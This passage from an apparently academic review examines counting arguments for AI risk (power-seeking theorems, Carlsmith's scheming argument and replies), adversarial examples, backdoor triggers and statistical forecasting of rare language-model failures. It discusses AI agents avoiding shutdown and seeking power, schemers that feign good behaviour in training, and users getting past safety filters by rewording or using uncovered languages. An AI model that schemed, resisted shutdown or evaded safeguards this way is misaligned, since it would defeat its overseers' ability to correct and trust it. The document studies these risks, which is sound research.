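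A trained network may also not be typical of the networks that fit the data. If the networks that gradient descent finds take up less volume than the exception set, the subgroup bound allows all of them to be exceptions. Their average accuracy suggests that they are exceptional in a good way, but two networks with the same average accuracy can fail on completely different inputs.

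## Arguments that most goals or most models would be dangerous

Some arguments about AI risk count the goals or models that training might produce, much as the volume hypothesis compares good and bad weight settings. In the general form given in *counting arguments in ai safety*, a space contains far more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In one argument, the Xs are goals that make gaining power useful. In another, they are models that only pretend to behave well.

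### A theorem about power

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

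*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses as an example Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, reduced to three end states. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that only the end state's reward counts, and that the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. Permuting the states changes which state gets which reward, giving six possible assignments.

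| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six permutations. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with either the cherry's or the apple's makes going right best. These swaps turn the two rows where going left is best into the four rows where going right is best. Any three different numbers would give the same result. With k end states on the right instead of two, going right would be best in k/(k + 1) of the permutations.

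Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for two branches that don't lead back to each other's states. It applies when relabelling states can turn one branch's options into part of the other's. They define a state's power, roughly, as the best an agent can do from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, death has a power of 1/2, and the junction before the cherry and the apple has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. A shut-down agent, like a dead Pac-Man, has no further options, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

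Gaining power is not always optimal, even on this definition. In another of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour on the way to most goals.

### How many is "most"?

In this theorem the cases are the different permutations of a reward function, and the measure counts each permutation once. (The theorem also covers permutations of a probability distribution over reward functions.) Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that at least as many permutations favour one branch as favour the other, not counting ties. If each branch has a single end state, the permutations split evenly, so by this definition each branch does at least as well as the other for "most" reward functions.

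This is much weaker than typicality, because it allows an even split, and Crane and Wilhelm require at minimum that a typical property hold more often than not. If the larger branch also has a useful option with no counterpart on the smaller one, it has an outright majority for at least some reward functions, but that majority can be small. Turner and colleagues also warn that two majority results may not hold together in most cases. For example, most permutations may give state A less power than B, and most may give B less than C, without most of them doing both.

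Turner and Tadepalli give a stronger result. If n separate swaps can each turn a preference for the smaller branch into a preference for the larger one, and never produce the same permutation twice, then at least n times as many permutations favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. To guarantee that at most one permutation in ten thousand favours the smaller branch, n must be at least 9,999.

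Ratios that large are plausible in complicated environments, so the majority there could be large enough to count as typical. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so if the reward depends only on the final screen, a huge majority of permutations favour leaving the room. They also show that the agent need not be optimal, as long as changing its reward function or some other setting can redirect its choices in the same way. It is harder to show that training picks goals as if every permutation were equally likely.

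### Does training pick goals at random?

Turner and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They noted that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They also mention Turner's argument that a trained agent need not pursue reward, because rewards adjust the network during training and do not have to become its goal. Turner later criticized counting arguments about AI and listed both papers among those he considered irrelevant.

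Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented by a reward function, chosen at random by training from those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states that it never saw in training.

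Training does not determine the rewards of unseen states, so swapping them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent can reach n unseen states that it can visit repeatedly, but collects the shutdown state's reward only once. If rewards are never negative and the agent is patient enough, shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of those n states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them makes avoiding shutdown better. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or 99% if n is 99.

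This is close to counting every function that fits the training data once, which the previous section showed to be a poor guide to trained networks. A typical goal under this measure gives unseen states rewards unrelated to those of familiar states. Trained agents do not seem to learn such goals. Krakovna and Kramar describe an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to its training. The example supports the worry that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, but it counts against the assumption that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list that assumption among those they would like future work to relax or test.

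Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the count also depends on how we divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland contains 98 possible end states and the rest of the world contains two. If all the rewards differ, the best end state is in Dreamland for 98% of the permutations of those rewards. If this count predicted behavior, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. It seems more likely that agents would value all the sheep-counting about equally, so the number of states doesn't predict what they would do. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where adding a hundred apples would not make survival more attractive to an agent that cares little which apple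 it gets.

Thorstad makes a similar point about his own values. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder as options, a crime ranks highest in three quarters of the permutations of his values among the four acts. This does not show that he could easily have grown up to prefer one of those crimes.

Even if most agents would avoid shutdown, they might not take power from people. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

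The measure can also be defended as a description of our ignorance rather than of training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, swapping the values of two outcomes should not change how likely we think a set of goals is. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects the claim to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. His assumption seems a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent, but designers know a good deal about how they trained it.

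Thorstad finds what we know about language models fairly reassuring. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, explaining that this would cause unnecessary harm. But a model only pretending to share our values would probably give the same answer.

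### The counting argument for scheming

In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined the possibility that training produces a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. His version of the counting argument is roughly as follows. A model that sincerely behaves well needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as covering the Sahara with solar panels or saving every species of beetle, because behaving well now would help it pursue that goal later. In this sense there are "more" schemers than sincere models that earn high reward. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

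Here the cases are models that earn high reward in training, and the measure counts their possible goals. The argument does not specify how large a majority schemers must be. If they made up 51% of the models, there would be "more" of them, but training would produce a sincere model almost as often. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version that does not count exactly. In this version, there seem to be many ways to be a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained with ordinary methods, so he was not claiming that schemers are typical.

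*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also starts from the fact that several goals can fit the same training rewards. The goal a model learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of training to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. The paper considers several factors that could lead to deception and treats the learning of undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain.

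### The same count applied to generalisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, but one that has only memorised its training data can give almost any output on new inputs. There are "more" networks of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should produce one, but trained networks routinely generalise.

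One of their examples is a network trained on 992 solved problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If every function that fits the 992 problems counts equally, a typical one gets only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

This is a strong objection to counting functions or goals, but it does not show that schemers are rare. A network that has only memorised its training data does badly on new examples from the same distribution, whereas a schemer does well on them as long as it sees no advantage in misbehaving. So the fact that trained networks generalise shows that training avoids memorisation, but not whether it avoids scheming.

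Some defenders of the counting argument also reply that engineers have already solved the problem of memorisation. The failures showed up in tests, so engineers could abandon the methods that led to it, while a schemer might pass the same tests. This reply has some merit, but ordinary ReLU networks favour simple functions even before training, so engineers do not seem to have needed to adjust their methods much to avoid memorisation.

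### Counting weight settings or descriptions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Belrose and Pope that we should not count functions. He said his own version of the argument had always been about weight settings or the lengths of the descriptions that specify models.

Counting weight settings is a better, but imperfect, guide to generalisation than counting functions. To apply it to scheming, we would need to know what share of the weight settings that earn high reward produce schemers. We would then have to recognise schemers from their weights, because schemers and sincere models behave alike in training.

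The other measure gives a model with an L-bit description a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Suppose sincere models and schemers have the same general abilities, which take the same number of bits to describe. A sincere model then needs s more bits to specify the goal we intended, while a schemer needs c more bits for the strategy of acting as intended during training and g bits for its own goal.

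There may be a huge number of possible goals, but they do not give schemers an unlimited advantage. If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the numbers 2⁻ᵍ for all the goals add up to at most 1, as with the codes behind the best bounds for large models. All the schemers together therefore have a weight of at most 2⁻ᶜ, compared with 2⁻ˢ for the sincere model, leaving out the factor they share. The ratio is at most

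2^(s − c).

Schemers could have up to 1,024 times the weight of the sincere model if s is 30 and c is 20, but they have less than a thousandth of its weight if s is 20 and c is 30. The argument then depends on whether the intended goal takes more bits to specify than the strategy of playing along, rather than on how many goals a schemer could have.

Nobody knows either number for a real model. A model that has already learned to plan and to reason about its own training might need few extra bits to pretend to have the intended goal, but one that has learned from human writing what people want might need just as few to specify that goal. There is evidence that random weights favour functions with short descriptions, but this does not establish that gradient descent would produce schemers and sincere models in the same proportions as random weights would.

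## How a rare failure can still be easy to reach

A trained model's failures can be very rare on random inputs and still be easy to cause. Suppose a model reads inputs of 10,000 bits and fails only when the first 40 bits match one particular string. A random input then makes the model fail with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². At one random input per second, finding a failure would take about 35,000 years on average, but someone who knows the string can cause one on the first try.

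Failures of this kind can be deliberate. Zhao describes how an attacker who corrupts part of the training data can implant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain a particular trigger, one the attacker knows from the start.

For anyone else, the difficulty of finding the string depends on what the model outputs. If an outsider can see only whether the model fails, all wrong strings look alike, and trying strings in turn takes about 550 billion attempts on average. If the model also outputs a confidence score that drops a little for each correct bit, the outsider can start from any string, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that lowers the score. This finds the whole string in at most 41 attempts. The exception set has the same measure in both cases.

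Every input is also within 40 bit flips of a failure. The average distance to the nearest failure is 20 flips, whereas two random inputs differ in about 5,000 bits.

### Small error sets on a sphere

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people often can't see the difference. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

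In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) use two numbers to describe the problem. The generalisation error, μ(E), is the measure of the error set E, and d(E) is the average distance from a random input to the nearest point of E. Surprisingly, d(E) can be small even when μ(E) is small.

On a high-dimensional sphere, if μ(E) is small but not zero, d(E) must be small too. Among sets of the same size, a round cap grows the least when we add all the points within a given distance of it, so at least as many points lie within that distance of an error set of any other shape.

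On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, as we saw, a random point's height above the equator is nearly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. A Gaussian quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins at a height of about 0.023. Half of all points lie above the equator, and each of these is within about 0.023 of the cap. So *any* error set of measure 1% lies within about 0.023 of at least half of all points, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

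In n dimensions, the distance that reaches half of all points is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian quantity exceeds with probability μ. The table gives this distance for n = 10,000, and also the distance that reaches 99% of points.

| Measure of the error set | Reaches half of all points | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.047 |
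| 10⁻⁴ | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.070 | 0.094 |

Making errors ten billion times rarer only triples the distance to them.

Whether a small step reaches the cap depends heavily on its direction. A random step of length 0.023 typically changes a point's height by only about 0.0002, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the direction of the cap. Testing the model with random noise of this size would therefore rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even though a step of the same length toward the cap would do so for half of all points.

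### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new random points.

They next searched for errors by starting from a random point and repeatedly moving in the direction that most increased the network's loss, while staying on the same sphere so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula above gives about 0.23, so the errors were somewhat closer than the geometry requires.

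They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure by sampling, its errors were about as far from typical points as that error rate allows. So on this task, a network's errors can be much further from typical points only if its error rate is lower.

A network can also avoid easily reached failures by making no errors at all. A simpler network, whose neurons square their inputs, reached a perfect solution when it had enough data. But in another run, Gilmer and colleagues started this kind of network at a solution with no errors and continued training. The average loss fell further, yet within 1,000 steps their search could find errors. Training to lower the average loss can therefore introduce rare failures into a network that had none.

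### Do photographs fill the space?

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem that applies even to a model with no errors on unaltered inputs. Suppose a model labels at most half of the 10,000-dimensional sphere "cat". The points with other labels then cover at least half the sphere, so by Lévy's inequality fewer than three in a million points on the sphere are more than 0.05 away from all of them.

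Images of cats, however, are not spread uniformly over a sphere. If their density is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, the density-ratio bound limits the share that are safe from a move of 0.05 to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ × V. When V is 1,000, more than 99.7% of cat images are either misclassified already or within 0.05 of a point that is classified differently. When V is a million, the limit is above 1 and therefore uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for a cube, which is a better model of images because every pixel value lies between fixed limits.

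They also pointed out that more pixels need not make images more vulnerable. Suppose we enlarge a picture of a digit by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels. The change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles in length, but so does the length of the image, so their ratio stays the same. The enlarged digits fill only a tiny part of the larger space, which makes V enormous.

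*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a classifier can withstand changes to its inputs up to a given size only if at least one class has nearly all its members in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could share the same small region. But if each class has its own such region, and the regions stay almost entirely apart when we enlarge them, a robust classifier exists.

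In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 radians of a pole, with every angle from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 10,000 dimensions, the first class occupies less than 10^(−10,000) of the surface. A flat cut at 0.1 radians separates the classes perfectly. Moving a point by 0.01 can change the answer for about 10% of the first class and practically none of the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, because the density of the first class has no upper limit near the pole.

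People recognise photographs despite tiny changes, so Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images probably occupy small regions. But their proof does not provide a general way to find a robust classifier. Zhao cites learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it.

### How much does geometry explain?

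Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, measured how much error sets have to grow among real images. They looked for a set containing 5% of CIFAR-10 images that grows as little as possible when we add every image an attacker could move into it by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The best set they found grew to only about 6.3%, whereas the best set found by an earlier method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), grew to about 18%.

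A model with a 5% error rate could therefore, in principle, withstand such attacks on nearly 94% of photographs. Real networks do far worse. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network that misclassified 5.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs when they were unaltered and 100% after attacks of the same size. Geometry accounts for very little of that difference. Prescott and colleagues caution, however, that they showed only that a model with such well-placed errors exists, and that there may be no way to find it by training.

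Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed an error set of measure 1% whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

The number of dimensions still seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, each at four resolutions. They estimated how much space each class fills by fitting a box around its images. For seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, a typical box took up about 10^(−35,000) of the volume of the cube of possible images. This estimate is rough, because most of the images were edited copies of a few hundred originals, but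 V would still have to be many orders of magnitude smaller for the theorem to apply.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher-resolution images were easier to attack. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded against the most robust network they tested. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated images. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer needed a mean squared change about two to four times as large, on average, as one who would accept any wrong answer.

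The number of pixels rose by a factor of 39 over the same range. If the classes filled the cube evenly, the theorem's limit on the mean squared change would fall by that factor. If the larger images only repeated each pixel, the limit for the best classifier would stay the same. The measured falls lie between these two cases, but they come from trained networks rather than the best possible ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the images or the design of the networks.

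Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation, based on the regions that a network assigns to each class. They started from images of random noise and adjusted them until the network classified them as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. Inputs to a standard CIFAR-10 network have 3,072 dimensions, and the resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of those. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it is likely to pass close to any photograph of a dog.

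Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to be harder to fool. This supports the explanation but does not show that having fewer dimensions makes a network harder to fool. Each search started from noise, which already varies in every direction, so the count of 3,060 may partly reflect the starting points.

Geometry allows rare errors to be close to nearly every input, and requires it if the data are spread evenly enough. But photographs are not spread evenly, and real networks have errors much closer to their inputs than geometry requires at their error rates. The more likely cause of these nearby errors is how networks learn to treat the vast space around the photographs, where they have no training examples. Zhao also doubts that high-dimensional geometry alone explains practical adversarial examples.

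### Search changes the distribution

Searching for a particular kind of input replaces the test distribution P with another distribution, Q, which can make the exceptions far more probable.

Blind search can do this only to a limited extent. Suppose someone draws N random inputs from P and picks one of them by any rule whatsoever. The chosen input can be an exception only if at least one of the N inputs is, so by the union bound

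Q(E) ≤ N · P(E).

For the model with the 40-bit trigger, choosing from a million random inputs raises the chance of failure from about 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻⁶.

This limit does not apply when each attempt builds on the last. The search by Gilmer and colleagues took at most 1,000 steps from each starting point. If the error rate was one in ten million, the chance of finding an error among 1,000 random points would have been at most 1 in 10,000. The search did much better because it used the network's loss to choose the direction of each step, much as the confidence score made it possible to find the trigger one bit at a time.

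A user can find a rare failure by simple trial and error, even without hostile intent. If each wording of a forbidden request has an independent 10⁻⁴ chance of getting past a filter, a user who tries a hundred wordings has about a 1% chance of success. A user who learns from each refusal may do better, and anyone who later copies a successful wording doesn't need to search.

An optimiser can find rare failures even when nobody is looking for them. Suppose an engineering firm uses a model to predict the strength of bridge designs. The model overrates one design in 10,000, scoring it above every design that it predicts accurately. If the firm picks a design at random, it has a 0.01% chance of picking an overrated one. But if it generates 100,000 random designs and picks the one with the highest predicted strength, that chance rises to more than 99.99%.

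## What testing shows about failures too rare to observe

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 random inputs and sees no failures. The model may never fail, may fail once in a million uses, or may fail once in 5,000, in which case the developer was lucky. Without further assumptions, a test with no failures can rule out only fairly high failure rates.

### The rule of three

If the model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). When p is 3/n, this bound is e⁻³, or just under 5%. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, the model would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, and call this the rule of three.

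For 10,000 tests the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴. A model with that failure rate would fail 300 times on average in a million uses, and it would still have a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

As in a PAC guarantee, the 95% describes series of tests, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 3/n.

The bound also depends on how the developer ran the tests. The inputs must come from the deployment distribution. If some inputs are up to M times as common in deployment as in the test, the bound rises to 3M/n. The tests must also be independent. If the 10,000 inputs are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model handles every wording of a question alike, the developer has run only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles.

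Repeated testing further weakens the evidence from a clean test. Suppose a team tests a model, finds a failure, makes a change that doesn't help, and tests again on new inputs. If every version fails at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, each has about a 5% chance of a clean test, so the chance that at least one of fourteen versions passes is about 51%.

To support a claim that a model's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure, because a model that fails at exactly that rate has a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many tests. At one test per second, this would take 95 years. To have a 95% chance of passing every test, the model would need a failure rate below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is much lower than the claimed rate. A rate of 10⁻⁹ is not unreasonably low for a popular language model, since at a billion queries a day it means one failure a day.

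### Learning from near misses

The rule of three counts a test the model nearly failed the same as one it passed easily. If each test also produces a score that is higher the closer the model came to failing, the developer can use the highest scores to estimate the highest score in a larger sample.

Engineers estimate the frequency of extreme floods in a similar way. Suppose a river's yearly peak exceeds 4 metres once in ten years and 5 metres once in a hundred. If each further metre makes a peak ten times rarer, a peak above 6 metres should occur once in a thousand years, even if nobody has recorded one.

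Extreme value theory studies when this kind of extrapolation is justified. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution that is not a single point as n grows, that distribution must be one of three types. The Gumbel type arises when high values become rarer roughly exponentially, as with the floods. The Fréchet type arises for heavier tails, where extremely high values are more common. The reverse-Weibull type arises only for quantities with an upper bound.

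The survival function S(t) is the share of cases above t. For the floods, the graph of log S(t) against t is a straight line, because each extra metre divides S by ten. We can then forecast a rarer flood just by extending the line. But the theorem does not determine which type applies to a given river or how many years of records are enough.

### From a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to forecast what a language model will do over many more queries than anyone has tested.

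Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of one in a thousand will rarely produce the behaviour in a single test, but a tester can still estimate p by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the tester can calculate p without sampling by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's successive tokens.

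Jones and colleagues then turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.53 when p is 1%, and 0.37 when p is 50%. It can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so every forecast of a score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next, they estimate the survival function of the scores. With m queries, the i-th highest score has about i/m of the queries at or above it. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares,

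log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment with n queries, they look for the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest score is −2.5, the highest is −2.0, and the scores between them lie on a line. The score then rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer. The highest-scoring query has a p of about 0.0006, so it produces a harmful answer about once in 1,600 attempts. Extending the line to 100,000 queries gives a top score of −1.0, so the highest-scoring query should produce a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would have reason to expect some in deployment.

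The straight line is an assumption. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's average loss falls regularly with more training. Choosing the best of more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that −log p for the best query might fall in the same way. This argument is only intuitive, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

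### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first studied requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, which they tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of these experiments, the behaviour they looked for was one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it.

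They also studied misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model to set it up as, say, a medical or sales assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights elsewhere.

They forecast the highest p among the queries and the share of queries with a p above some threshold. For the harmful sentences, they also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries.

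The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful key word, share of queries above threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful sentence, at least one in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
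| Misaligned answer, highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answer, share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Forecasts of the highest p used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the result for 10,000 to 90,000. For the chance of at least one harmful sentence, the deployments ranged up to 500,000 queries, which required reusing some queries.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, though, and on the ordinary probability scale the average error was below 0.02. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

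Underestimates are the more dangerous mistakes, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The specific sentences are only a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. They included only topics where no query had reached a p of 50% in the evaluation. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether it would exceed 50%.

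None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, a scale at which checking it in advance is impractical. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores cover only the range from one query in a hundred to one in a thousand, which is one factor of ten. A forecast for a billion queries extends the line by six more factors of ten.

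The queries in the test and in the simulated deployment also came from the same source. Real users may change their queries once they see what works, which would make failures much more common than forecast, as the previous section showed.

### Why the forecast is usually too high

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (ICML 2026, later retitled *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*), Schwarzer and Niekum analyse where the method's errors come from. They find that it overestimates on average even if the true tail is perfectly straight.

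Part of the reason is how the method places the highest scores on the graph. It places the highest of 1,000 scores as if about one query in 1,000 exceeded it. The true share varies from sample to sample, and its average on a log scale is one in 1,780. The method places the tenth-highest score almost correctly, at one in 100 when the corresponding average is one in 105. The top scores therefore look more common than they usually are, and the line rises too quickly as queries become rarer. The line rises faster still because the method fits rarity to the scores and then solves for the score.

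With a straight tail, ten scores, and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast is too high. It equals the highest score expected among about 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment contains, so a developer who relies on the forecast will on average be too cautious.

The shape of the tail also affects the forecast. If the probability of high scores falls faster than exponentially, the forecast is even more likely to be too high. A Gaussian tail falls this fast, although the distribution of its maximum approaches the Gumbel type. If the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, the forecast can be too low.

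Both kinds of error occur with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum computed several scores from WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The scores included reply length and the toxicity that a classifier assigned to a prompt. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores. They suspect that three of these scores have an upper limit, so the line keeps rising after the true tail has flattened out.

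In another experiment, they tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They used only 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among prompts in a larger set, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the median forecast was too low for some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and larger models weren't consistently easier to predict. So although the forecasts err towards caution when the tail is straight, a developer can't count on that for an actual model.

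### A kind of input that the test missed

The forecast is most dangerous when a rare group of inputs has a much higher failure rate than the rest and the test happens to contain none of them. Suppose every query to a model asks for dangerous instructions, one query in 100,000 is in a language that the model's safety training did not cover, and the model complies with 90% of the requests in that language.

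A developer tests 1,000 random queries before a deployment of a million. If ε is the share of queries in the rare language, the chance that the test contains none of them and the deployment contains at least one is

(1 − ε)¹'⁰⁰⁰ × [1 − (1 − ε)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰],

which is about 99% when ε is 10⁻⁵.

Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary queries scores above −2.5, and this threshold rises by 0.1 for each further factor of ten in rarity. Even if the developer fits this line perfectly, the forecast score for a million queries is −2.2, so the most dangerous query should work about once in 8,300 attempts. But the deployment will contain about ten queries in the rare language, and the model will comply with about nine of them.

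A better forecasting curve would not help. A second model could behave identically on ordinary queries but handle the rare language as safely as it handles those. In the 99% of tests that contain no query in that language, the two models produce the same results with the same probabilities. Any forecasting method that declares the safe model safe in 95% of tests must therefore declare the unsafe one safe in at least 94%. A method can flag the unsafe model more often than this only if it also flags the safe one more often.

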